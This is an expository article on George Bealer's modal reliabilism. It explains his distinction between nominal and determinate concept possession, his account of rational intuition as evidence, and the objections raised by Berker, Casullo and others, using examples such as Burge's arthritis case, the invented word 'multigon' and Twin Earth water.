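# Determinate and nominal concept possession in modal reliabilism

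## Having a concept and understanding it

Modal reliabilism is a theory of basic sources of evidence, meaning sources that do not owe their standing to any other source. George Bealer developed it in the 1980s and 1990s. He holds that a basic source must have a necessary tie to the truth, although the tie may hold only for the most part and only for thinkers in good mental condition. He counts intuition as a basic source, and in *A Theory of the A Priori* (1999) he traces its tie to the truth back to what it takes to understand a concept. The theory therefore needs a distinction between merely having a concept, which Bealer calls nominal possession, and fully understanding it, which he calls determinate possession.

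### Burge's two cases

The distinction starts from examples by the philosopher Tyler Burge. *Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979) describes a man who has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis. He correctly thinks that he has had it for years. He also thinks that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, that stiffening joints are a symptom, that arthritis is better than liver cancer, and that his arthritis has now spread to his thigh. When he tells his doctor about his thigh, the doctor says this is impossible because arthritis is specifically an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, drops the idea and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

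It is natural to say that this man had a false belief about arthritis. This description fits his reaction to the doctor better than the alternative, that he had a private concept covering thighs as well as joints and so believed something true. He accepts the correction and does not protest that he meant something else by the word.

Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history and sensations, in a community where doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments. The man uses the word correctly there when he complains about his thigh, but his beliefs are not about arthritis, since "arthritis" does not mean arthritis in that community and he knows no other word that does. Because nothing inside the man differs between the two situations, Burge concludes that what a person believes depends partly on their social surroundings.

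The philosopher Michael McKinsey disputes that conclusion in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, arguing that the example comes nowhere near showing what people on either side of the debate have taken it to show. But Bealer needs the example to show only that people can have beliefs involving a concept while being wrong about what falls under it, which is much less than Burge needs.

In Burge's other case, as Bealer recounts it, a person does not know whether a contract has to be in writing. He can still believe that he has entered into a contract, and he may be right. But if someone asks him whether a spoken agreement could be a contract, he has no answer.

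The arthritis patient has an error in his grasp of a concept, which Bealer calls misunderstanding. The person in the contract case doesn't know the answer to a question that someone with a full grasp of the concept could answer, which Bealer calls incomplete understanding. Not every error or gap in knowledge about arthritis is a failure to understand the concept. Someone who is wrong about how many people have arthritis may still fully understand what it is.

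### Nominal and determinate possession

Bealer defines the weaker notion this way: a person possesses a concept at least nominally if and only if the person has natural propositional attitudes toward propositions that have the concept as part of their content. A propositional attitude is a mental stance, such as belief, desire or wonder, toward something that can be true or false. The word "natural" excludes artificial relations that a philosopher might invent as a counterexample, such as the relation of believing a proposition that happens to be Fermat's Last Theorem. Both of Burge's characters easily meet the definition. So does a rheumatologist, because "at least nominally" also covers people who understand a concept fully. Bealer adds that readers who doubt that "having a concept" has so weak a sense in ordinary English may treat the definition as a stipulation.

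Another, odder way to possess a concept nominally depends on how others attribute beliefs. People routinely use their own concepts when they attribute beliefs to animals, small children and members of other cultures. A dog owner who says that the dog believes the family is going on holiday need not suppose that some state in the dog's head has exactly that content and makes the dog run to the car. By ordinary standards, the remark may still be quite proper. Some philosophers think that such practices reveal what belief is, or even make it what it is. On that view, the dog really does have the belief, because interpreters are right to describe the dog that way.

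Bealer (1998), in *A Theory of Concepts and Concept Possession*, does not commit himself to this view of belief, but he designs his account to hold even if the view is true. He therefore classes such beliefs as nominal possession. If they exist, they involve the concept and so satisfy the definition. But they exist because of how other people talk, and nobody would infer from them that the dog grasps what a holiday is.

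He then defines the stronger notion, on which a person possesses a concept in the full sense if and only if the person possesses it at least nominally, and does not do so with misunderstanding, with incomplete understanding, merely by satisfying attribution practices, or in any other such weak way. He calls this "determinate possession" and thinks it is what people ordinarily mean by understanding a concept. If the everyday phrase does not fit exactly, he would keep the technical notion and drop the phrase. He cites Aristotle on substance and Russell on acquaintance as precedents for picking out a notion by examples first and analyzing it afterward.

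The definition is informal. To apply its last clause, a reader has to see what error, gaps and borrowed beliefs have in common, and so what else would count as "such" a way. Bealer concedes that a negative characterization is only a start. His positive definition, which appeals to the intuitions a thinker could have under improved conditions, is meant to replace the list. It aims to define completely determinate possession and allows understanding to come in degrees.

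Bealer extends the same vocabulary from concepts to propositions. He holds that a person understands a proposition only if the person understands the concepts in it. The arthritis patient misunderstands the concept of arthritis, and he also misunderstands the proposition that he has arthritis in his thigh. He does not fully understand even his true beliefs about arthritis, such as the belief that he has had it for years, because they contain the same concept. This holds even if he has good reasons for those beliefs.

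### Using the word

Being able to use a word is different from possessing a concept, whether nominally or determinately. The arthritis patient is, in Burge's description, "generally competent in English", and he talks about his wrists and ankles exactly as his doctor would. He could do so for years without revealing his misunderstanding. Similarly, Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell a beech from an elm. He could use both words in conversation and rely on experts to sort the trees, but Bealer holds that a person in roughly this position does not possess the two concepts determinately. Such a person could not even begin to do the science of beeches and elms without help.

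A speaker can also fully understand a concept after using the word for it in only a limited range of cases. Bealer imagines a woman who introduces a new word, "multigon", in her private journal, simply by using it. She applies it to pentagons, octagons and other many-sided figures, but the question of whether it applies to triangles has never come up. Bealer finds it plainly possible that she already possesses a definite concept determinately, although her use of the word so far does not show whether triangles fall under it. Having used a word correctly so far is therefore weak evidence about which kind of possession a speaker has. The revealing cases are the ones the speaker has not yet met, such as the triangle for this woman or the thigh for Burge's patient.

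### Concepts, propositions and properties

Bealer uses "concept" to mean a part of a proposition, whereas many psychologists use it to mean a mental representation that one person has and another lacks. On his account, propositions are what "that"-clauses stand for. In "it is true that snow is white", the speaker ascribes truth to the proposition that snow is white. Propositions can be true, false, possible or necessary, and people believe or doubt them. Concepts are the parts that play the role of predicates when one analyzes a proposition, as the concept of being white does in the proposition that snow is white. Bealer argues that propositions and concepts would exist even if nobody ever thought of them. Possessing a concept is therefore a relation between a thinker and something independent of the thinker, which is how a thinker can get a concept wrong.

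Properties belong to the world that concepts describe, and two concepts can correspond to one property. On a widely held view, which Bealer shares, the property of being water is the property of being H2O. But someone can have beliefs about water without knowing any chemistry, so the concept of being water is not the concept of being H2O. A statement that two such concepts correspond to the same property can therefore be informative, and Bealer's tests of understanding rely on statements of this form.

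### Intuition

Bealer uses "intuition" in a narrower sense than the everyday one, in which a nurse may have an intuition that an infant is ill. For him, to have an intuition that something is so is just for it to seem so intellectually, rather than through the senses or introspection. His example is one of de Morgan's laws in logic, which relate "and", "or" and "not". One of them states that "not both A and B" amounts to "not A or not B". On first reading it may seem neither true nor false. After a moment's thought it suddenly seems true, and that conscious episode is the intuition.

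When someone has a rational intuition, the kind that interests Bealer, its content also seems necessary. For example, it seems that if P is true, then it must be that P is not untrue. Most people expect a house to fall when someone digs away the ground beneath it, but they can conceive of its staying up, so Bealer classes that expectation as a physical intuition and sets it aside.

Bealer separates intuition from belief by pointing to cases where someone has one without the other. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines end in arrowheads that point in opposite directions, and one line looks longer, even to someone who has measured both and firmly believes that they are equal. Bealer finds an intellectual parallel in the Liar paradox. It seems obvious that a sentence is true exactly when things are as it describes them. But when applied to the sentence "This sentence is not true", this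 principle implies that the sentence is true if and only if it is not. Bealer therefore no longer believes the principle without restriction, yet it still seems true to him. Conversely, he believes many theorems because he has seen the proofs, although they seem neither true nor false to him.

The paradox also implies that either the principle about truth or some equally compelling principle of logic is mistaken. At least one intuition is therefore false, unless people have misreported what seems true to them. Bealer accepts this and rejects the traditional doctrine that intuition is infallible.

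Not everyone recognizes these seemings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) cites David Lewis, for whom intuitions "are simply opinions", and Timothy Williamson, who reports that he finds in himself only a conscious inclination to believe when he considers standard philosophical examples. Marcus William Hunt attacks the argument from persistence. He points out that some intuitions fade as people change their theories, as when a committed utilitarian stops feeling that it is wrong to kill one person to save five, while some beliefs survive any amount of contrary evidence. The stubborn attitude in the Liar case might therefore be a belief that persists alongside the opposite belief.

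Hunt is right that persistence alone does not prove that intuitions are a separate kind of mental state. But the person who has measured the lines does not seem conflicted about their length, and many people who have worked through the Liar would say the same of themselves. Either way, those who side with Williamson can ask nearly the same question about inclinations to believe, namely whether understanding a concept makes such inclinations likely to be correct.

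### The a priori, and two kinds of necessity

A person has a priori justification for a proposition when their reasons for thinking it true come from understanding or thinking about it, not from observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* contrasts "all vixens are female", which one can see to be true by thinking about what a vixen is, with "all vixens are cunning", which one would have to check by observation. One may still need experience to acquire the concept of a vixen. A priori justification also doesn't guarantee certainty. Kant thought it a priori that every event has a cause, and many physicists now believe that some subatomic events have none.

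Whether something is a priori depends on how people can know it, while whether it is necessary depends on how things could have been. There is more than one kind of necessity. The laws of nature rule out travel faster than light, but many philosophers think that the laws themselves could have been different. If so, faster travel is possible in a wider sense. A truth is metaphysically necessary if it could not have been otherwise even in that wider sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) uses gold as an example. Plausibly, nothing could be gold without having atomic number 79, however much it looked like gold, yet chemists had to discover the number by experiment. On that view, some necessary truths are not a priori. A minority of philosophers hold that the laws of nature are themselves metaphysically necessary, in which case the two kinds of necessity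 would coincide.

Bealer ties understanding a concept to the intuitions that a thinker could have, where "could" means metaphysical possibility. Suppose that a woman has never seen gray, and that the laws of nature guarantee that any attempt to give her the experience would kill her. Bealer holds that she may still fully understand a color concept, even though she will never be able to consider whether it applies to gray. Her understanding depends on how gray would strike her, or someone whose situation was the same from the inside, if the barrier were absent.

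### What full understanding would have to deliver

Nominal possession does not guarantee true intuitions, since someone can nominally possess the concept of arthritis while thinking that arthritis can occur in a thigh. Bealer claims that determinate possession does provide a qualified guarantee, and that this follows from what understanding is. If a thinker's intuitions about a concept were persistently wrong, even under the best mental conditions, we should conclude that the thinker did not fully understand the concept.

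Even if that is correct, it leaves open who understands which concepts. Bealer maintains that most of the central concepts of logic, mathematics and philosophy, including necessity, knowledge, causation and goodness, could be possessed determinately by some thinker or other. This is a claim about what is possible, and actual people might not possess those concepts determinately. Burge's patient did not suspect that he misunderstood the concept of arthritis until his doctor told him, and he could have learned the same from any dictionary. People who disagree about what knowledge or goodness is have no comparable authority to consult, so a person could misunderstand one of those concepts for a long time without finding out.

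## Why intuitions would be evidence on Bealer's view

Philosophers constantly use intuitions as evidence. In a standard example, a driver sees what look like sheep in a pasture and believes that there is a sheep there. The animals he sees are white poodles, but by chance a real sheep is standing out of sight among them. His belief is true and justified, yet it seems that he does not have knowledge. Intuitions like this one persuaded many philosophers to give up the old definition of knowledge as justified true belief. But using something as evidence does not make it evidence, as Bealer illustrates with astrology charts. So he first argues that intuitions are evidence, and then tries to explain why.

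### The self-defeat argument

Bealer's opponents are empiricists who count only experience and observation as evidence. In *The Incoherence of Empiricism* (1992), a symposium with P. F. Strawson, he attributes three principles to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine:

1. Empiricism: a person's evidence consists of that person's experiences and observations.
2. Holism: a person is justified in accepting a theory exactly when it is the simplest overall account of all or most of their evidence, or a part of that account.
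3. Naturalism: the natural sciences, with the logic and mathematics they need, are the simplest overall account of all or most of what a person experiences and observes.

Together these imply that only the natural sciences, with their logic and mathematics, are justified. Quine's followers use this result against claims about necessity and meaning. They argue that scientists could state everything they need in a simple logical language that cannot express necessity or definition, so such claims would be unjustified.

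Bealer applies the result to the three principles themselves. They contain the words "justified", "simplest", "theory", "explain" and "evidence", none of which belongs to the basic vocabulary of the simplified science. Quineans cannot define these words in scientific terms, because by their own argument the simplified science cannot state definitions. They could stipulate meanings for new words, but a stipulation would not tell anyone what a word already in use, such as "evidence", means. The principles are therefore not part of the natural sciences, and by their own standard nobody is justified in accepting them.

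Bealer finds holism and naturalism plausible, so he blames the first principle. He would replace it with "moderate rationalism", the view that a person's basic evidence consists of experiences and intuitions. Intuitions about what counts as evidence or as an explanation could then support all the principles.

The argument does not seem to apply to empiricists who don't share Quine's doubts about meaning, as Selim Berker's seminar notes, *A Rationalist Account of Intuitions (Pt. 1)* (2007), point out. Albert Casullo makes a similar point in *Intuition, Thought Experiments, and the A Priori*, and says that many empiricists today reject Quine's position.

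Bealer has two further arguments that do not depend on Quine's views about meaning. One concerns the judgments any theorist has to start with, such as what counts as an observation or a simple explanation. Bealer holds that empiricists make these judgments by intuition. If the intuitions are unreliable, the errors will spread through the whole theory, and the theorist will have no sound starting point for correcting them. If the intuitions are reliable, our intuitions about what counts as evidence should be reliable too, and Bealer says many of those support counting intuitions as evidence. Casullo replies that many empiricists report no such intuitions and find intuition mysterious.

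The other argument compares empiricism with "visualism", an invented doctrine that accepts visual experience as evidence and rejects touch and hearing. Visualism is plainly arbitrary, and Bealer asks why excluding intuition is any less arbitrary. We can reject a supposed source of evidence, such as a political leader's pronouncements, when the best theory based on our other sources gives us no reason to trust it. But we could not use sight to reject touch in this way, because touch seems just as basic as sight. Bealer says that intuition, too, seems as basic as experience.

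Casullo then imagines people to whom the leader's word seems as basic a source of evidence as sight. They could not reject the leader by Bealer's procedure, and they would be in a stalemate with everyone else. Bealer's argument therefore has force only for people who share his sense of which sources are basic. Many philosophers probably do, but even they learn from it only that they cannot consistently dismiss intuitions. They still need to know what connects intuitions to the truth.

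### Basic and nonbasic sources

Bealer thinks any explanation of why intuitions are evidence has to involve reliability. A list of rules for what counts as evidence would describe our practice without explaining it. He also rejects explanations that appeal to usefulness, coherence or convention, because he thinks they would count things as evidence that clearly are not. This leaves reliabilism, the view that a source provides evidence because it is suitably tied to the truth.

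Reliabilism fails if it is applied to every source of evidence, because reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for a source to provide evidence. If everyone around a person systematically lies to him and he cannot detect it, what they tell him is unreliable but still gives him reasons for belief. Suppose someone else has clairvoyant hunches that are reliable by a law of nature, but she has no reason to think they are. Bealer holds that these hunches give her no evidence.

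Bealer therefore requires reliability only of basic sources. No other source has more authority than a basic one. Calculator readings and tree rings are clearly nonbasic, and he also puts testimony and the observation of physical objects in this group. His basic sources are intuition and phenomenal experience (how things look and feel to a person).

Bealer suggests a different test for nonbasic sources of evidence. Something is such a source for a person if the best comprehensive theory built from that person's basic sources would count it as reliable, even if the theory is wrong about this. The victim of the lies has good reason to believe that people mostly tell the truth, so testimony passes. The clairvoyant's hunches fail because her best theory does not support them.

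In *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy*, Bealer argues that intuition could not be a nonbasic source of evidence, like a calculator whose record we have checked. He says that a purely empirical theory would contain no claims about necessity, and so could not count our intuitions about necessity as reliable. This argument again relies on Quine's austere picture of science. An empiricist who thinks that science can include claims about necessity could still hope to check intuition by its results. Bealer also appeals directly to the intuition that intuition is basic, but Casullo doubts that this is how anyone settles such questions. He notes that when philosophers debate whether testimony is basic, they compare it with perception or ask how children learn from their parents, and nobody simply reports an intuition that it is basic.

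### The telepathic guesser

Contingent reliabilism holds that a basic source is reliable because of a law of nature that could have been different. Bealer's main counterexample is a creature that guesses whether certain extremely difficult mathematical propositions are true. Much more intelligent beings on a distant planet have worked out which ones are true by ordinary reasoning. Whenever one of these propositions comes up, they telepathically cause the creature to guess correctly, and a law of nature guarantees that this works. Nobody on the creature's planet knows that these beings exist, and nobody there could ever prove the propositions or even check that they are consistent with one another.

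Bealer asks whether the creature has any evidence for Fermat's Last Theorem just by guessing that it is true. He thinks it plainly does not, although contingent reliabilism implies that guessing is one of the creature's basic sources of evidence. In a variant without the telepathy, the creature's innate wiring makes it guess correctly about a list of roughly a billion propositions that fit into no theory known to any living creature.

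A defender could add the condition that a basic source evolved because its reliability helped the species survive. Bealer replies that correct guesses might have helped the creature's ancestors survive, without anyone noticing, while still being guesses.

The case shows that a lawful connection with the truth is not enough for evidence. Bealer's explanation is that the connection is contingent. But he also describes a guess as more like a choice than a seeming, so perhaps the creature lacks evidence because nothing seems true to it. A proper test of his explanation would replace the guesses with vivid intellectual seemings produced in the same way. Many people would be less sure that these seemings provide no evidence.

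Bealer gives a second argument in *On the Possibility of Philosophical Knowledge* (1996). If the reliability of our intuitions about necessity were contingent, there could have been a species whose intuitions about necessity were usually wrong, but so systematically that it made the same practical decisions as we do. Natural selection could not have favored our ancestors over this species. Contingent reliabilists could not then explain why our intuitions about necessity are mostly true.

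### The necessary tie

Modal reliabilism replaces the law of nature with a necessary connection. Bealer looks for the weakest natural connection that admits the right sources and excludes the wrong ones. Infallibility is too strong, since the paradoxes show that some intuitions are false. Requiring infallibility only of ideal thinkers would sort the sources correctly, but he thinks a weaker condition would too. He calls whatever a source presents as true, such as the content of an intuition, a deliverance of that source. On his final analysis, a candidate source is basic if and only if, for cognitive conditions of some suitably high quality, necessarily, if someone in those conditions were to process the source's deliverances theoretically, the resulting theory would correctly assess the truth or falsity of most of them.

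The first qualification makes the tie relative to cognitive conditions, such as intelligence, memory and attentiveness, because a confused or forgetful person might build a bad theory from good intuitions. These conditions may be better than any human has, although Bealer thinks we come closer to them for elementary propositions. He also needs it to be possible for some thinker to meet them, since otherwise the analysis would be empty.

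The tie is also holistic, meaning that it runs through a whole theory. The theory can assess a false intuition correctly by classing it as false. A logician whose theory rejected the unrestricted principle about truth, which leads to the Liar paradox, would have assessed that principle correctly even if it still seemed true.

Finally, the tie holds only for the most part. Bealer leaves open that there are paradoxes nobody could ever resolve, and that an incomplete understanding of a concept might distort some intuitions even in good conditions. He rules out only that such failures could be the norm.

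The guesser fails this test because its success depends on the distant beings. A creature with equally good cognitive conditions could have received falsehoods, and a theory built on its guesses would then have been mostly wrong. The belief that there is no largest prime cannot be false, but someone might have acquired it under hypnosis, so Bealer excludes it with the same restriction to natural attitudes he uses to define nominal possession.

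### What "process theoretically" permits

The analysis depends on how the thinker gets from deliverances to a theory. In *A Rationalist Account of Intuitions (Pt. 2)* (2007), Berker presents a dilemma about the phrase "process theoretically". If it allows a thinker to develop any theory, the consequences are plainly unacceptable, since people can build absurd theories from excellent data. If it means developing the right theory, or the simplest one that explains most of the deliverances, then the thinker has to use reasoning and intuition to do so. The definition would then treat intuition as legitimate before anyone had tested it.

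Bealer describes a disciplined procedure in which theorists collect intuitions, criticize them, build a theory that systematizes those that remain, test it against new intuitions, and repeat the process until the results stabilize. So he has to face the second half of the dilemma, and his own examples show how serious it is. If theorists may use their intuitions as additional data, a brilliant thinker could work out which of the telepathic creature's guesses were true. The resulting theory would assess most of the guesses correctly, so guessing would count as a basic source.

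To prevent this, Bealer has to say that only the candidate source supplies data, while intuition guides the theorist's method. But he denied empiricists a similar distinction in his argument about starting points, where he held that a theory is only as good as the intuitions about simplicity and explanation that guided it. By that standard, a theory built from experience depends on intuition too. Experience would then pass the test for a basic source only with help from intuition, although a basic source is supposed to have its authority in itself.

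Bealer could drop the theory and require only that, in good cognitive conditions, most of the deliverances themselves must be true. Berker objects that, on this simpler version, perception will not count as basic if "cognitive conditions" covers only what is inside the thinker, and reliable telepathy might count if it also covers the surroundings. Bealer can accept the first result, because he already classes the perception of physical objects as nonbasic. But the simpler version would commit him to more than he wanted to claim, because most individual intuitions would have to be true in good conditions.

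### Casullo on the source of intuitions

Casullo's main criticism concerns an earlier step. Bealer identifies rational intuitions by the fact that they seem necessary to the thinker. To refute empiricism, he also has to show that they do not derive from experience. Casullo argues that we cannot tell what produced a mental state from how it feels. The judgment about the driver and the poodles might result from years of hearing people use the word "know", even if it seems necessary to us. Finding out would take empirical research into the processes that produce intuitions, and these might differ for intuitions about logic and intuitions about knowledge.

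Casullo also asks what such an intuition is evidence for. If it is evidence that a proposition is necessarily true, then mathematicians who know by intuition that a proposition is true should also know that it is necessary, yet many have no view about that. If it is evidence only that the proposition is true, then knowing that the proposition is necessary would take a further intuition, in which its necessity seemed necessary, and Bealer has not shown that people have such intuitions. Bealer could perhaps reply that one intuition can support both claims, and that a mathematician may conclude only that the proposition is true.

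Casullo wants rationalists to gather empirical evidence that intuitions are reliable and do not depend on experience, because empiricists would have to respect it. He also asks for evidence that intuitions actually cause the beliefs they are supposed to justify. In *Empirical Evidence for Rationalism?*, Joel Pust resists this second demand. He holds that if it now strikes someone that "taller than" is transitive, and she consciously believes it, her belief is justified whatever caused it. He may be right, but his argument leaves open whether the intuition itself came from experience.

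Bealer thinks that no experiment could test the necessary tie. The tie concerns thinkers in very good conditions, so even if human intuitions always failed, that might only show that humans fall short of those conditions. The agreement he finds among people's elementary intuitions cannot confirm the tie either, so he has to defend it by philosophical argument.

### The missing explanation

Even if the analysis sorts the sources correctly, it doesn't explain why intuition should have a necessary tie to the truth. Bealer thinks neither traditional empiricists nor traditional rationalists explained why their basic sources have such a tie. He doesn't think this is a reason to distrust intuition, since our ancestors could rely on observation without knowing how it worked. But he uses the tie to explain why intuitions are evidence, so without an explanation of the tie, he would have replaced one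 unexplained fact with another. The question is especially pressing for mathematics, because numbers don't affect our minds the way trees affect our eyes.

Bealer holds that intuitions are tied to the truth because of what it is to possess a concept determinately. Berker doubts that this establishes the tie Bealer's theory of evidence requires. On that theory, most of a thinker's assessments must be correct in good conditions, so an account of understanding would have to guarantee at least this.

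## Bealer's definition of determinate possession, step by step

Bealer reaches his positive definition of determinate possession through a series of drafts, each correcting a fault in the one before. He starts with invented examples of people who coin words in private.

### Two private words

The woman who coined "multigon" in her journal, for figures such as pentagons and octagons, has never considered whether triangles or rectangles count. Bealer supposes that the concept she determinately possesses corresponds either to the property of being a closed, straight-sided plane figure or to the property of being such a figure with five or more sides. (His dictionary gives both definitions for "polygon".) One day she asks herself whether a triangle or a rectangle could be a multigon. She is intelligent, attentive and free from distraction, and she fully understands the question.

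Bealer thinks her intuition would be correct. If multigons are closed, straight-sided figures of any kind, it would seem to her that a triangle could be one. If they need at least five sides, it would seem to her that a triangle could not. If the wrong answer seemed true to her, or neither answer did, Bealer says we should conclude that either she had no determinate concept or her mental condition was not really normal.

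Because the journal is private, no experts or dictionaries can settle what "multigon" means. Berker asks, in *A Rationalist Account of Intuitions (Pt. 2)*, whether it helps Bealer's case that the woman in his example introduces the word through use, or whether this obscures the main issue. It helps in one way, because if she had begun with a definition, she could have answered the question about triangles by looking it up, and her answer would have told us little about intuition. But it also invites the objection that her word had no definite meaning for triangles until she considered them, in which case her intuition gave the word a meaning and there was no earlier fact for it to get right. Bealer simply assumes that the concept was definite all along.

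Another of his examples seems designed to make that assumption easier to accept. In *A Theory of Concepts and Concept Possession*, Bealer describes a logician who starts writing a new kind of formula in his notes. The formula could mean either that something is A or that the property of being A has an instance. These are different propositions, although neither could be true without the other. Bealer argues that the difference lies in the basic grammar of the notation, so there must be a fact about which one the logician means. If someone asked him, the right answer would seem true to him. But because the two propositions are equivalent, his use of the formula gives us even less reason to choose between them. Anyone who doubts that "multigon" had a definite meaning will probably have the same doubt here.

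In the other main example, a woman coins the word "chromic" for shades of color as she experiences them. She applies it to red, blue and purple and withholds it from black and white. She has never experienced gray. Being chromic is either being any color except black and white, or any color except black, white and gray. Eventually she has a vivid, lasting experience of gray and wonders whether it is chromic. Bealer says her intuition would be correct here too.

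She had no concept of gray, so unlike the woman with the journal, she could not have asked the decisive question earlier. Bealer still thinks she already understood the concept of being chromic. He uses the example against Christopher Peacocke and James Higginbotham, who, as he reads them, hold that anyone who understands a concept already has implicit knowledge of every knowable necessary truth about it. This woman could not yet have known whether some chromic shades are gray. Bealer's definition therefore has to concern the intuitions she could come to have, even if a law of nature prevents her from ever seeing gray.

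### The first definition and its faults

The question about triangles only tests one concept. For a general test, Bealer uses property-identities, which are propositions saying that the property of being F is the property of being A. F is the concept under test, and A can be any description. One property-identity for "multigon" states that being a multigon is being a closed, straight-sided plane figure. The denials of such propositions also serve as tests. This gives a first definition:

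*A thinker determinately possesses a concept if and only if, for every property-identity p about that concept, the thinker would have intuitions that imply p if and only if p is true.*

The word "imply" matters because the property-identity itself need not seem true to the thinker. It is enough that a triangle seems to the woman with the journal to be a possible multigon, since this rules out the definition that requires five or more sides.

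However, she might give a wrong answer because she misunderstands the concept of a triangle, even though she understands "multigon" perfectly. Bealer therefore defines a mode of understanding whole propositions, which he calls determinateness. It is the mode m such that, necessarily, for every thinker and every property-identity p that the thinker understands in mode m, p is true if and only if the thinker would have intuitions that imply p. On his definition, someone determinately possesses a concept if they determinately understand some proposition that contains it. Defining a mode also lets him avoid circularity. And he does not have to specify how much confusion about background concepts is too much, because a thinker who is too confused does not understand the proposition in mode m.

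Bealer finds several faults with the definition because it still depends on what intuitions the thinker "would" have. People have intuitions in response to questions, and the definition does not specify which questions the thinker would ask. A thinker who was tired or not very intelligent might have a false intuition about a hard question, or none at all. Which intuitions a thinker would have also depends on the laws of psychology, which could have been different, whereas a definition of understanding should hold in every possible situation.

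### A priori stability

To remove the word "would", Bealer asks what a thinker could conclude about p by building a theory from her intuitions and repeatedly testing it against new ones, while acquiring new concepts and trying to keep mere opinion from distorting her intuitions. Her best theory may imply at one stage that p is true and at a later stage that p is false. Eventually the answer may stop changing, whatever new cases and concepts she considers.

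Even then, a more intelligent or attentive thinker might reach a different answer. Bealer illustrates this with the Barber Paradox. No barber could shave all and only the people who do not shave themselves, because he would shave himself if and only if he did not. Such a barber may seem possible at first, but a thinker whose intelligence increased might immediately see the contradiction. A verdict is therefore a priori stable only if it would also survive every possible improvement in the thinker's cognitive conditions.

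In the 1999 version, Bealer states the condition in two parts. A thinker settles with a priori stability that p is true if and only if there is some level of cognitive conditions, l, and some conceptual repertory, c, such that:

1. At level l and with repertory c, the thinker seeks a theory based on her intuitions about p, and the theory affirms p.
2. Necessarily, if she does the same at any level at least as high as l and with any repertory that includes c, the theory again affirms p.

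The thinker must understand p in the same mode throughout. One cognitive level counts as higher than another only if it is at least as good in every relevant respect, so Bealer does not need a single scale that weighs memory against attention. The thinker who improves can be the original thinker or an epistemic counterpart, meaning someone in another possible population whose situation is the same from the inside.

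A made-up grid for the multigon example illustrates this. Suppose multigons are closed, straight-sided plane figures of any kind, and let p be the proposition that they are. Repertory A covers the many-sided figures the woman has already labeled. B adds triangles and rectangles, and C adds stars whose sides cross. D adds the distinction between a corner, where two sides meet, and a point where they merely cross. The entries show what her best theory implies about p.

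| | Repertory A | Repertory B | Repertory C | Repertory D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 4** | no verdict | **true** | **true** | **true** |
| **Level 3** | no verdict | **true (stable from here)** | **true** | **true** |
| **Level 2** | false | true | false | true |
| **Level 1** | false | false | false | no verdict |

With repertory A, she has considered only multigons with at least five sides. At the lower levels she hastily concludes that all multigons must have at least five, while at the higher levels she notices that her examples don't settle the question. Once she can think about triangles, she gets the right answer at level 2. But when she then considers stars at the same level, she loses track of their sides. The stars seem to her not to be multigons, so she gives up p.

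The verdict is stable from level 3 with repertory B, because it is "true" there and stays "true" however far she moves up or to the right. It is also stable from level 2 with repertory D, since the distinction between corners and crossings makes up for her weaker memory. The definition requires only one such starting point. The mistakes elsewhere in the grid do not count against her understanding, because she could overcome them without changing her mode of understanding.

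In the 1998 version, Bealer considers only situations in which the level and the repertory have both improved. On that wording, the verdict would already be stable at level 2 with repertory B, because the "false" beside it involves a richer repertory but the same level. The difference between the 1998 and 1999 versions disappears if thinkers can always improve further, since anyone who meets the 1998 condition can meet the 1999 condition one step later. But if there were a highest possible level, the 1998 wording would count every verdict reached there as stable, because there would be no higher level at which to overturn it.

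### Correctness and completeness

With a priori stability in place of "would", Bealer defines determinateness as the mode m such that, necessarily, for every thinker and every property-identity p that the thinker understands in mode m, p is true if and only if it is possible for the thinker to settle with a priori stability that p is true. The "if and only if" combines two conditions:

- **Correctness:** if the thinker could settle with a priori stability that p is true, then p is true.
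- **Completeness:** if p is true, then the thinker could settle with a priori stability that it is.

Misunderstanding violates correctness. As long as Burge's patient keeps his mistaken grasp of arthritis, he could think carefully about imaginary patients and still conclude that people can have arthritis in the thigh. Incomplete understanding violates completeness, because the person who does not know whether contracts have to be in writing could reflect forever without reaching an answer, unless he filled the gap and so changed his mode of understanding.

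Bealer accepts a surprising consequence of completeness for mathematics. The continuum hypothesis states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. If no possible thinker could reach an a priori stable answer to some question like whether this is true, Bealer says we should conclude that nobody completely understands the concept of a set, or of membership in one. Mathematicians might be moving among several similar concepts without settling on one. He calls this "intellectually disturbing" but not intolerable. Someone who thinks that mathematicians plainly understand what a set is, whether or not the continuum hypothesis can be settled, will see this consequence as a reason to doubt the completeness condition.

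Some theories of properties would make completeness too strong for another reason. On these theories, properties that necessarily have the same instances are the same property, and a property's description can include any condition, however irrelevant. If God necessarily exists, then being a tomato is the same property as being a tomato while God exists. Anyone who determinately understood this identity could then establish by reflection that God exists. Bealer doesn't want a definition of understanding to imply this. He suggests either adopting a theory of properties on which the identity is false or excluding such contrived identities from the test, if necessary without defining "contrived".

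### Water and H2O

The identity of water with H2O presents a more serious problem for completeness. Bealer accepts that the property of being water is the property of being H2O, and that nobody could discover this without observation. But the completeness condition implies that anyone who determinately understood this identity could establish it by reflection. So either no chemist determinately understands it, which is absurd, or the condition is too strong.

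Bealer weakens it by asking what reflection can tell us about water. He uses Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Suppose that all the water on Earth is H2O. Most philosophers who consider the case have the intuition that XYZ would not be water, however similar it looked and tasted. A thinker can have this intuition without knowing what water consists of. It would be enough to know that water has some hidden composition and that anything with a different composition is something else.

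Life on Twin Earth is the same from the inside as life on Earth. People there have a word that sounds like "water" and their own true proposition about what the liquid consists of. This proposition is an epistemic counterpart of ours, since it plays the same part in their thinking. Bealer's weaker condition is that if a property-identity is true, a determinate possessor could settle with a priori stability that the identity has some true counterpart. So a chemist need only be able to tell by reflection that a community whose situation was the same as ours from the inside could have a true proposition that played the same part, not that water is H2O.

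This condition tests what Bealer calls a concept's categorial content, roughly the kind of thing the concept applies to. In the 1998 paper, he argues that even this weaker requirement is substantial by comparing "water" with "drink". Suppose that everything we drink contained certain hydrocarbons, and that people on Twin Earth quenched their thirst with something chemically different. What they drank would still seem to be drink, although XYZ does not seem to be water. Something is drink because of its use, whereas composition matters to whether something is water.

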